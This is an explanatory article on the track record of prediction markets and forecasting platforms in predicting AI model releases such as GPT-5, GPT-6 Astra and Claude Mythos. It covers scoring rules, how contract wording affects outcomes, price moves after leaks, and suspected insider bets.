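# The track record of prediction markets and forecasting platforms on near-term AI releases and benchmarks

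## What are AI prediction markets, and how is a forecast scored?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Most of the money goes on sport, politics and cryptocurrencies, but people also bet on artificial intelligence. They bet on whether a company will release its next model by a given date, how high a model will score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems), or which firm will top the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Other people publish probabilities for the same kinds of event without betting, on forecasting platforms or in surveys. Many of these forecasts have now come due, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

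AI is a small part of prediction-market trading. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades made from November 2022 to March 2026 on Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges. Tech, the category nearest to AI, drew about $260 million, or 1% of the money.

### From price to probability

A contract is a yes-or-no claim, such as "GPT-5 is released by August 10", which Polymarket listed in 2025 before OpenAI released the model. A Yes share pays $1 if the claim comes true and nothing otherwise, and a No share does the reverse. Together the two shares are worth exactly $1, so the exchange creates a pair when two buyers' offers add up to $1. In the example in Polymarket's *Prices Orderbook*, one person offers 60 cents for Yes, another offers 40 cents for No, and each gets one share.

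Someone who thinks a release has an 80% chance of happening values a Yes share at 80 cents, so they expect to gain five cents by buying one at 75. Buying Yes pushes the price up, and people who doubt the release push it down by buying No. The price settles where the two sides balance, and people read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance.

That balance can differ from the average opinion, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) takes this result as a starting point. Suppose people who believe the probability is 76% hold three quarters of the money, people who believe it is 10% hold the rest, and everyone stakes all they have. The numbers of Yes and No shares then match at a price of 75 cents, although the average belief, weighted by money, is just under 60%.

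Fees add a second gap. On Tech contracts, Polymarket charges whoever accepts a standing offer 0.05 × p × (1 − p) per share, where p is the price. A hundred Yes shares at 75 cents cost $75 plus a 94-cent fee, so the buyer breaks even on average if the chance of Yes is nearly 76%. A buyer of No at 25 cents pays the same fee and breaks even if the chance of Yes is about 74%. If the chance is between those two figures, accepting either offer loses money on average, so a pricing error of about a point can persist.

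Thin trading is a bigger problem. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 31, 2026?* (2026) recorded a Polymarket contract on another OpenAI model at 79 cents, up more than 11 points in a day when only $766 changed hands. The displayed price may also be stale or the result of a chance trade. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, but switches to the last trade price if those offers are more than 10 cents apart. On Kalshi, the other large exchange, Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, found a contract that had last traded at 25 cents while buyers were offering 15 and sellers were asking 24. The "25%" came from a trade of 38 shares, worth $9.50.

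Prices can also overstate the chance of an unlikely event because traders' money is tied up until the contract pays out. If the exchange pays no interest on the stake, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere has no reason to pay more than about 96 cents for No on a one-year contract, even if they are certain the event won't happen. The Yes price can therefore stay at 4 cents even when no trader thinks the event will happen.

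How much this matters depends on the subject. Le studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices far from the deadline tend to be too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a price of 75 cents more than a month ahead corresponds, on average, to an event that happens about 81% of the time, and the effect is stronger in politics. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices in Kalshi's sports contracts matched outcome frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near the end. On Polymarket as a whole, purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, an instance of the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to overpay for unlikely outcomes (though the margin of error on that figure includes zero). These findings don't provide a correction for AI contracts, because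 Le has no technology category, Moshrefi looked only at sport, and the Tech results in the Polymarket data change with how the trades are weighted.

### Markets, platforms and surveys

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Polymarket Explorer's *Will GPT-5 be released by August 10?* lists about $3 million in trading volume and 1,481 traders for the GPT-5 contract.

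Manifold works the same way but uses play money. Its market *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) was about a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and paid out on June 9. Traders there risk no cash, so they forgo no interest while a stake is locked, but they also have much less reason to correct a small error.

Users of a forecasting platform don't trade. On Metaculus, they enter a probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates or numbers, and the site combines these into its Community Prediction, a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Unlike in a market, wealthy forecasters have no more influence on the result than poor ones. One of the site's AI questions is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system.

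A survey records forecasts at a single point in time. For example, organisers might ask 500 machine-learning researchers what score the best model will reach on a named benchmark by the end of next year. The respondents may well know more than most traders, but their answers stay fixed, while a market price can change with each new leak. A difference between a January survey and a November market price therefore mostly reflects the news from the ten months between them.

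### What counts as a release

Every contract and platform question needs a resolution, which is a decision, under rules written in advance, that the answer was yes, no or a certain value. The rules can matter as much as the event. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the finance researcher Richard Borghesi warns that a price may reflect only short-term sentiment or "the way a contract happens to be written".

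For AI releases, the difficulty is usually in defining "public". The GPT-5 contract required that the general public be able to use the model by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on August 10, 2025. An open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join counted, but a closed beta or a product called GPT-4.5 did not. Manifold's question about Claude Fable was looser, since access for developers alone would have been enough.

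Such a clause proved expensive in 2026 for traders in contracts on Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kalshi's contract required a model called Mythos to be released "to the public, outside of a closed beta". On June 9, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and released a version with extra safeguards to everyone else as Claude Fable 5. The price for a release before August 1 fell by 82 points that day, to 7%, according to Octagon AI's *Anthropic Mythos release date prediction market odds* (2026). Under Polymarket's rules, the same model under another name would count if Anthropic or credible reporting confirmed the match, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*. That probably explains why a Polymarket contract on a Mythos release by June 9 resolved Yes, as Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* shows, while Kalshi's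 contract for June 15 settled No.

Contracts on related models again had different outcomes on September 1, this time within a single exchange. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations that day. Hari reports that Kalshi's contracts on the next "Mythos-class" model, for which a model named Fable also counted, paid Yes that afternoon. Kalshi's contracts on Mythos itself stayed open.

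Even a plain word leaves room for judgement. Polymarket ruled that Cardi B's dancing at the 2026 Super Bowl was a "performance", while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

### The Brier score and calibration

Yes-or-no forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A price of 75% scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if it does not. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, a baseline that any serious forecast should beat.

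Squaring looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows what goes wrong with the obvious alternative, which pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, someone who honestly says 17% would average 0.72 points, and someone who says 5% would average 0.80. The rule rewards exaggeration. With the Brier score, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

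p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance, so forecasters do best on average by reporting their honest estimate. The first term reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove. It is 0.1875 for an event with a true chance of 75%, and 0.25 for a coin flip. A mediocre score can therefore reflect either poor forecasting or hard questions, so comparing scores across different sets of questions is risky.

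Metaculus now bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it penalizes false certainty much more. If a forecaster raises a probability from 99% to 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, while the Brier score hardly changes.

The Mythos contracts show how much a forecast's score can depend on a contract's wording. Before the June 9 announcement, the Kalshi price for a release before August 1 was 89%. The contract settled No, so that price scored 0.79, which is very poor. If the rules had counted Claude Fable 5, the same price would have scored 0.01.

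For a numeric question, such as what score a model will reach on a benchmark, the forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats this as a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold ("at most 60?", "at most 61?") and combines the Brier scores. Lower is again better, and a forecast scores best when its range is narrow and close to the actual result.

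Calibration is a separate test of whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. You can check it by grouping forecasts by their stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. Here are 28 invented release contracts, with each price taken a week before the deadline.

| Price | Contracts | Expected Yes | Actual Yes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
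| 10% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.25 |

The overall Brier score is 0.19. In the bottom row, only 62.5% of the 75% contracts came true, but eight contracts are too few to show that the market was overconfident. A perfectly calibrated market would do that badly or worse about one time in three. Distinguishing a gap of that size from chance would take around fifty contracts.

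Those fifty would also have to be separate events, and AI contracts often are not. Kalshi had eight Mythos contracts with different deadlines, and one announcement made all eight forecasts wrong. Counting them as eight failures would count one mistake eight times. How contracts are counted can even reverse a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents when related contracts were first grouped by event.

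### Why one miss proves little

In August 2026 both exchanges gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Hong lost to David Crowley, 39.34% to 39.81% (DeFi Rate, *Prediction Markets Miss Again as Crowley Upsets Hong*, 2026). Luana Lopes Lara, a founder of Kalshi, replied that "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, 2026).

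The reply is correct, because 95% favourites should lose one time in twenty. The Wisconsin upset is still some evidence of overconfidence. It is three times as likely in an overconfident market whose 95% favourites lose 15% of the time as in a well-calibrated one, where they lose 5% of the time. But nineteen wins by other 95% favourites would be about eight times as likely in the well-calibrated market, so the twenty results together would be evidence for good calibration.

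Kalshi's answer would excuse any miss. Only a count of how all the other 95% contracts resolved can support it. The critics need a full count too. Grigera Naón mentions two earlier candidates who lost after being given about a 75% chance, but upsets are more likely to make news than favourites' wins, so a list of upsets cannot show how often favourites lose.

Luck also affects scores over larger samples. Metaculus ran a simulation on 64 of its resolved AI questions, assuming that the crowd's probabilities were exactly right. The crowd's simulated Brier score was still worse than its actual score nearly a quarter of the time.

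### Calibration, sharpness and early warning

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose 30 of 90 release contracts come true. Anna says 33% every time, which is calibrated, and gets a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. Ben says 80% for 30 of them, of which 24 come true, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 come true. He is also calibrated but scores 0.11, because his forecasts separate the likely releases from the unlikely ones. Forecasters call this quality sharpness, meaning how far the probabilities move from the middle toward 0 or 100%, and it is useful only when the forecasts are also calibrated.

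Neither quality measures how much early warning a forecast gives. That depends on lead time, the interval between the moment the forecast becomes informative and the event. In the last trades on the GPT-5 contract, buyers paid 99.8 or 99.9 cents for Yes. Those prices were sharp and right, but they came too late to help anyone prepare.

Metaculus partly addresses this by averaging each forecast's score over the time the question was open. An analyst using market prices has to choose when to read them. A contract on a release "by December" can settle as Yes early but as No only at the deadline. Reading the price "a week before the release" uses a date that nobody knew at the time and leaves out every contract where nothing was released. A fair test sets the reading dates in advance, such as 30 days before each contract's deadline, and includes those contracts.

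## How well have markets predicted model release dates?

Forecasts of release dates have been accurate in the last few days before a launch and poor a year ahead. Ten to twelve months before GPT-6 came out, the median forecast on Metaculus was six to nine months too late. Three or four weeks before launch, market prices implied a date nine days too late for GPT-5 and sixteen days too late for GPT-6. The evidence comes from very few launches, most of them OpenAI's, and some of the largest errors came more from a contract's wording than from misjudged timing.

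### GPT-5 and the date ladder

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. About four weeks earlier, play-money traders on Manifold gave a 24% chance of a release before August and a 75% chance of one before September, which implies a 51% chance of a release in August. Their market, *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, was a date ladder, meaning a set of contracts on one event with successive deadlines. Subtracting each contract's price from the next one's gives the probability of a release between those two deadlines.

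| Deadline | Price | Period | Chance of release in the period | Chance per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | 24% | Rest of July | 24% | about 1.1% |
| Before September | 75% | August | 51% | 1.6% |
| Before October | 85% | September | 10% | 0.3% |
| Before November | 87% | October | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Before December | 89% | November | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Before 2026 | 92% | December | 3% | 0.1% |
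| None | – | 2026 or later, or never | 8% | – |

The daily figures assume that a launch is equally likely on every day within a given month. This is crude, since companies rarely launch at weekends, but it allows a median date to be calculated from the ladder. The cumulative probability passes 50% on August 16, nine days after the actual launch on August 7, when it was about 36%.

Subtracting one contract's price from another also magnifies small pricing errors. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, recorded Kalshi prices of 93 cents for "before November 1" and 92.5 cents for "before 2027", each the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' offers. Subtracting the first from the second gives a probability of minus 0.5% for a release in November or December. Hari attributes this to thin trading in the later contract.

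A ladder also shows how much a forecast should change as time passes without a launch. July ended without one, so traders who had learned nothing else should have dropped July's 24% and scaled up the rest, which raises August to 51/76, or 67%. By the same arithmetic, the July ladder implies about a 16% chance of a launch between Monday, August 4 and Sunday, August 10. Early that week, however, Polymarket traders put the chance of a release by August 10 at 75%, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025). The article attributes this to a podcast appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, his comments on X and leaks to the press. Some of the 59-point gap may reflect the difference between play-money and real-money traders, but most of it probably came from news. GPT-5 launched about three days later, within the period the traders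 had forecast.

Metaculus forecasters also came close. On *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), the last Community Prediction, from 1,229 forecasters, had a median of August 14. Its lower quartile was July 30, so a quarter of the probability was still on dates at least a week in the past, probably because many people had not updated old forecasts. A smaller group of 113 did slightly better on *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), with a median of August 12.

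Those medians date from the very end of the questions. The announcement question had been open since March 2023, and its accurate final forecast followed two years of forecasts that were not much use. Over the question's whole life, the crowd averaged a score of 7.0, only a little better than the zero it would have earned by spreading probability evenly over all the permitted dates.

The crowd was at 99.9% on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) when it resolved Yes, but that was on August 8, the day after the launch, so the figure may reflect no foresight. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) resolved No. Its creator had ruled in July that an announcement without public access would not count. OpenAI missed the deadline by a week, and the 24% on Manifold's larger ladder suggests that most play-money traders expected the miss.

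### Twelve contracts, one launch

Polymarket offered many separate contracts on GPT-5's release date. Struct, which runs the Polymarket Explorer site, has pages for twelve of them, which together drew about $6.6 million in trading. Three had deadlines of July 31, August 5 and August 10. The other nine each covered a single day: August 5, August 6 and every day from August 8 to August 14.

OpenAI's launch date decided all twelve contracts, just as a single fact decided Kalshi's eight Mythos contracts. OpenAI launched on August 7, so "by August 10" came true and the other eleven did not. Someone who gave each of the nine single days a 5% chance would have earned a nearly perfect average Brier score of 0.0025 on those nine, without knowing anything about OpenAI's plans.

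Adding distant deadlines makes a forecaster look better in the same way. The six prices on Manifold's July ladder have an average Brier score of 0.03, but the two for deadlines in real doubt, before August and before September, average 0.06. A seventh contract on "before 2030", which takes no skill to price, would have improved the overall average further.

Accuracy on release dates is better measured per launch than per contract. An analyst can record one error in days for each launch, or score all of a launch's contracts, with their different deadlines, together as one probability distribution over dates. Both methods count GPT-5's launch as one observation, however many people traded on it.

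### GPT-6 and the long-range miss

Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, the Metaculus user exmateriae (2025) asked the site's forecasters *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* By October 2025, 16 people had answered, and their median was March 9, 2027. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That was 187 days before the median date, and less than 11 months into the 17-month wait that forecasters had expected as of October.

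With so few people answering, the median moved considerably. It was May 6, 2027 in September, when 15 had answered, and May 27, 2027 in mid-November, when 17 had. The middle half of the October forecast ran from September 26, 2026 to December 15, 2027. The launch came before this range, even though the range spanned more than 14 months. It also came before the middle half of the September and November forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect outcomes to fall below their lower quartile a quarter of the time, so this miss is not a serious failure.

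Extrapolating from earlier releases would have given a less accurate date for GPT-6 than the Metaculus forecast did. Hari gives the gaps between OpenAI's numbered models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 as 16, 33 and 29 months. The average is 26 months, which would put GPT-6 in October 2027. The Metaculus forecast was about seven months earlier than that, but still six months later than the actual release.

Real-money traders seem to have been more accurate. In mid-November 2025, Polymarket traders priced a GPT-6 release by the end of 2026 at about 71%, according to a copy of the exchange's page on the model (Polymarket (2026)). Metaculus's quartiles that month imply a chance of roughly one in three. The questions differed slightly, since Polymarket would also accept a model "recognized as a successor to GPT-5" under another name.

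That page is useful for its prices but not for its AI-written notes, which give three different causes for the same 20-point rise: the launch of GPT-5.1, a denial by OpenAI, and the unveiling of a model that OpenAI did not disclose until nine months later. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism checked such notes on 152 Polymarket markets, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that almost a third of the annotated markets had links to Associated Press articles that do not exist.

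By mid-August 2026, traders had much more information. OpenAI had disclosed on August 1 that its next major model was Astra, and Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) implied a 13% chance of release by August 31, 40% by September 15, 78% by September 30 and 89% by October 31. Spreading the probability evenly within each interval gives a median release date of September 19 and about an 18% chance of release by September 3.

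A safety concern probably helped push those dates back. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, including some of Astra's. Traders had to guess how long a safety hold would last and whether a pause in training would delay the version already built. OpenAI restarted a large paused training run on August 28 and launched Astra six days later.

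The last hint was much easier to interpret. In a post on September 1, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating, judged its safeguards sufficient and said it planned to make Astra available "soon". Hari reports that on the Monday night before the post, buyers on Kalshi were offering 73 cents for a contract on a release before September 18, and that by Wednesday morning they were offering 93 cents.

| Launch | Time before launch | Forecast | Result |
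|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 weeks | Manifold: median August 16, 2025 | 9 days late |
| GPT-5 | About 3 days | Polymarket: 75% by August 10 | Came true |
| GPT-5 | Final forecast | Metaculus: median August 14 | 7 days late |
| GPT-6 | Nearly 12 months | Metaculus: median May 6, 2027 | 245 days late |
| GPT-6 | 11 months | Metaculus: median March 9, 2027 | 187 days late |
| GPT-6 | 10 months | Metaculus: median May 27, 2027 | 266 days late |
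| GPT-6 | 3 weeks | Polymarket: median September 19, 2026 | 16 days late |
| GPT-6 | 1 day | Kalshi: 98–99% for Astra before October 1 | Came true |

### A bet on the name

Through August 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its Astra model would be released as GPT-6. The news site The Information had reported in late July that the company had not decided and might release it as another GPT-5 model. Contracts on the release date of GPT-6 therefore depended on what OpenAI named the model as well as when it was released.

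In mid-August, Polymarket traders thought that OpenAI's next big model would probably arrive in September, but were unsure what OpenAI would call it. The price for a release by September 30 was 43% for GPT-6, as Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* shows, and 78% for Astra. For September 15, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* has GPT-6 at 21%, compared with 40% for Astra. Someone who looked only at the GPT-6 prices would have concluded that the model would probably not arrive in September.

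Two ladders like these make it possible to isolate the doubt about the name. If the only model that could become GPT-6 is Astra, then

P(GPT-6 by a date) = P(Astra by that date) × P(the name is GPT-6, if Astra is out).

The last term is the GPT-6 price divided by the Astra price. At mid-August prices, it was 55% for the end of September and 53% for the middle of the month. These estimates are rough because trading in GPT-6 was thin and a successor with a different name might have counted under Polymarket's rules.

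Kalshi's rules separated the model from its name more clearly. One set of contracts paid out only for "a model called GPT-6 or greater", and the other paid out for Astra whatever its commercial name. On the afternoon of September 2, the day before the launch, the October 1 contracts were priced at about 88 cents for GPT-6 and 98.5 cents for Astra. The ratio between these prices was 89%, the same as for the September contracts.

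The market's probability had been far lower than 89% a few hours earlier. Hari found that the GPT-6 contract for October 1 traded at 17 cents by 11 am and at 83 to 85 cents by 12:27 pm, while the Astra prices stayed at 93 cents or more. OpenAI published nothing that day. Since the model did turn out to be GPT-6 Astra, the market's record depends heavily on which hour is scored. A forecast of 19%, the late-morning bid, gets a Brier score of 0.66, and the afternoon's 88% gets 0.01.

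Hari also gave six AI models the rules and the dated public record, but no market prices. Their median estimates were an 83.5% chance that Astra would be released before October and a 39% chance that it would be called GPT-6. The low estimate for the name was reasonable, because OpenAI had made five official statements about Astra, none of which used "GPT-6". The market was closer on both the date and the name, but one launch can't show whether its traders had better judgement or better information.

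### Five kinds of release

OpenAI announced GPT-5 and opened it to the public on the same day, so none of the GPT-5 contracts depended on how "release" was defined. According to Hari, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026 and made the model generally available on July 9. Both dates fell before the deadline of Polymarket's July 31 contract, which had once traded at 79 cents, but a June 30 contract would have depended on whether the preview counted as a release.

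OpenAI launched GPT-6 in more stages. On September 3 it gave access to "a limited set of organizations" and promised access for paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Schoon's headline described it as a model "you can't use just yet" (Schoon, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*). On September 4 OpenAI extended access to Business customers and subscribers to its $100 and $200 monthly plans, but subscribers to the $20 Plus plan were still waiting (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*).

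So the release date depends on whose rules apply:

- An announcement was enough for the Metaculus question on GPT-5. A rule of that kind gives September 3 at the latest.
- Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6* required commercial access for "at least some users", which also fits September 3. (That market's own deadline was June 1. Traders gave it a 9% chance in May, and it passed without a release.)
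- Kalshi excluded closed betas but accepted an expensive subscription, which fits September 4.
- Polymarket required access for the general public and ruled out private access of any kind. September 3 fails that test, and September 4 probably passes.
- Manifold's GPT-5 ladder required a model that was free or available at a reasonable cost, for which it gave the Plus plan as an example. By that standard GPT-6 was not out until some time after September 4.

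A difference of a day or two in a release date can decide a contract. On September 2, Polymarket traders were paying 85.5 cents for contracts on Astra being released by September 3. They were right about the launch day, but under a strict reading of the rules they should still have lost.

Such gaps may become common, because companies now have safety reasons to release models in stages. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI first limited the model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, and compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Forecasts of public access then have to account for how dangerous the company thinks the model is, as well as when its engineers will finish it.

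Exchanges have responded mainly by tightening the rules on which model names count. The day after the launch, Polymarket opened *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), whose rules accept "Astra 6.1" or "GPT Astra 7" and exclude any further rollout, mode or snapshot of GPT-6 Astra. The rules on access still require only that the model be open to the general public.

### Do the errors run early or late?

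Every error in days in the table above is late, but much of this apparent bias is unavoidable because forecasts made shortly before a launch have little room to be early. On the eve of a launch, the only dates still open are launch day and later, so an up-to-date median can't be early. Three weeks before, it can be at most three weeks early but any number of days late. Only forecasts made many months ahead have much room to err in both directions, and GPT-6 is the only launch here with such forecasts.

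A fairer test is how much probability the forecast gave to a release on or before the actual date. For well-calibrated forecasters, that figure should fall below 50% about half the time. It was 36% for GPT-5 four weeks ahead and 18% for GPT-6 three weeks ahead. The long-range forecasts for GPT-6 put it below 25%. Both launches came earlier than traders expected, but neither was a great surprise. Two early launches are weak evidence of bias, because well-calibrated forecasts would produce two in a row about a quarter of the time.

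Claude Mythos came later than traders expected. Kalshi traders had given an 89% chance that Anthropic would release it to the public before August 1, 2026, but access was still restricted on that date. By September 2 they were paying only 13 or 14 cents for a public release before 2027, according to Hari. Part of the error was about naming, because Claude Fable 5 did not count as Mythos. Counting Mythos, two launches came sooner than expected and one later, so the three cases show no clear lean in either direction.

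The Kalshi market on Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro provides almost no evidence of how well markets predict release dates. SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026), a promotional guide, gives prices of 50 cents for Yes and 56 cents for No on a release before August 1. These are prices for buying, so they add up to more than a dollar, and the midpoint for Yes is 47%. The guide also gives the same prices for an August 16 deadline, so it is unclear which deadline they apply to. Traders had no firm view, and a 47% forecast scores about the same either way: 0.28 if the model is released by the deadline and 0.22 if it is not.

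A larger sample could easily show a false pattern if it included only released models. It would count GPT-5 and GPT-6, which came sooner than expected, but leave out Mythos and any other model that people expected and never got. Forecasters would then appear to predict release dates that are too late, even if their errors were evenly balanced between too early and too late.

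## How much do leaks, rumours and insider trades move the prices?

A leak can move the price of an AI release contract by tens of points in a few days. In April 2026, the Polymarket price for OpenAI announcing GPT-5.5 by April 23 rose from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from one of the company's products. The effect of insider trading is harder to measure. Observers have spotted many well-timed bets on OpenAI and Google launches, but most of the evidence is circumstantial. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026, but those charges are about celebrity search rankings rather than AI launches.

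### From a leak to a price

Launch plans can leak when a developer finds an unreleased model's name in a product's code, a journalist hears a date from a source, or an executive hints at a launch on X. An employee who knows the date may also bet on it.

In each case, the price changes only when people trade or change their offers. Suppose a contract on a release this week trades at 30 cents, and a developer who has just found the model's name in a software update puts the chance at 70%. Other traders are offering 500 Yes shares at 31 cents, 500 at 35 and 1,000 at 42. The developer buys them all for $750, leaving 50 cents as the lowest offer. Other traders notice the jump, look for a reason and find the model's name in the update. Some buy, and sellers cancel or raise their offers. The price stops rising when nobody with money to spare thinks the shares are worth more than the lowest offer.

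How far a price ought to rise after a clue depends on how often the same clue appears without a launch. If a new model's name is in the company's code in 60% of launch weeks and 10% of other weeks, finding it multiplies the odds of a launch by six, which raises a 30% chance to 72%. If engineers tend to add names months ahead, and a name is there in 50% of other weeks, finding it raises the chance only from 30% to 34%. Traders have to guess these frequencies, usually from a handful of earlier launches.

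Anyone can see the trades on Polymarket's blockchain, though not the reasons for them, so some people look for insiders by watching for new accounts that place large bets shortly before an announcement. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a bet from October 2025, when the owner of a new wallet put $40,000 on OpenAI launching a web browser before the end of the month, and made $7,000. Insider Finder, a monitoring tool from Polysights, flagged the bet on X, where followers could copy it. Polysights is an analytics service with 24,000 users and a $25,000 grant from Polymarket.

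Traders who copy a flagged wallet can push a price too far. They know only that somebody placed a large bet, and the price already reflects that bet. If they treat the wallet's bet and the higher price as two separate signs of a launch, they count the same information twice. They are also easy to fool, since someone with no inside information can open a new wallet, buy heavily and sell to them at a profit.

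Roughly 85% of the trades that Polysights' creator, Tre Upshaw, flagged on X won, but whether such trades are profitable depends on the prices paid. The browser bet cost $40,000 and paid out $47,000, so the buyer paid about 85 cents a share on average. A trader who pays 85 cents and wins 85% of the time only breaks even. The size of the order may have pushed up the price, but in that case followers who bought afterwards probably paid even more.

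### GPT-5.5 in April 2026

The GPT-5.5 leak came from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) gives Polymarket prices on April 23 and a week earlier. Subtracting each deadline's price from the next one's, as with GPT-5's date ladder, gives the market's probability of a release between those deadlines and shows how it changed over the week.

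| Announcement | A week earlier | April 23 |
|---|---|---|
| By April 23 | 64% | 93% |
| April 24–30 | 25% | 5.9% |
| After April 30, or never | 11% | 1.1% |

Traders had already put the chance of an announcement by the end of April at 89%. The change was mostly in which week they expected it. Of the 29 percentage points the first row gained, 19 came from the following week and 10 from later dates.

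The rise from 64% to 93% probably understates the effect of the news, because the price should have fallen as days passed without an announcement. If traders had spread the 64% evenly over the seven days to April 23, the price would have fallen to about 20% by the last morning. The news multiplied the odds by about 50 if the starting point is 20%, or by about seven if it is 64%. The right starting point is probably somewhere in between, because traders may well have thought some days likelier than others.

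It is also unclear how much of the rise the leak caused. Miller attributes the jump to it, despite rating its source as one of the less credible kind, but other news came out in the same week. For example, a seven-point rise at 4:17 pm probably happened because traders expected a livestream. Isolating the leak's effect would require prices from just before and just after it appeared. The timing of the sudden rise in Kalshi's GPT-6 contract on September 2 is known precisely, but its cause is unknown.

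A small amount of money could have caused much of the movement in the GPT-5.5 price. About $75,000 had changed hands in the April 23 contract, and $930 was enough to shift the price by five points. If offers had been equally plentiful at every price, about $5,400 would have been enough to cause the whole 29-point rise. So we can't tell from the price alone whether hundreds of traders believed the leak or only one did.

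### When the information is wrong

Traders who act on leaks risk being confidently wrong. When Miller wrote, on the day of the deadline, the GPT-5.5 contract was still open. The move from 64% to 93% improved the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.005 if the contract settled Yes, but worsened it from 0.41 to 0.86 if it settled No. The move improved the expected score only if the true chance of Yes was closer to 93% than to 64%, which means above 78.5%. Traders who regularly move prices this way because of leaks therefore improve the average score only if the event happens at least about four times in five.

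News coverage is a poor guide to how often leaks are followed by launches, because those leaks make good stories and people soon forget the ones that came to nothing.

Even real inside information can turn out to be wrong. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how this happened in the Google engineer's case. According to the complaints, the engineer looked up Google's confidential data for its annual Year in Search list and bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person of 2025. The data later changed, and the engineer switched to the singer d4vd, who did come top. Anyone who copied the first bet and held it would have lost money.

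A company can also postpone a launch at the last moment. Even a trader who knows the right day may lose if the contract's rules exclude a limited launch like that of GPT-6 Astra.

### Suspicious bets on AI launches

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, compiled the largest collection of suspicious bets. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by Wired, the company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as probably based on knowledge from inside OpenAI. They included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The most striking cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser, when the owners of 13 wallets with no previous activity bet a combined $309,486 on the launch date.

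It would be odd for 13 unconnected newcomers to bet an average of nearly $24,000 each on one product. But launch rumours also attract new customers without inside knowledge, and one person can open several wallets. A fair test would count every new wallet used for a large bet on an OpenAI launch, including those that lost.

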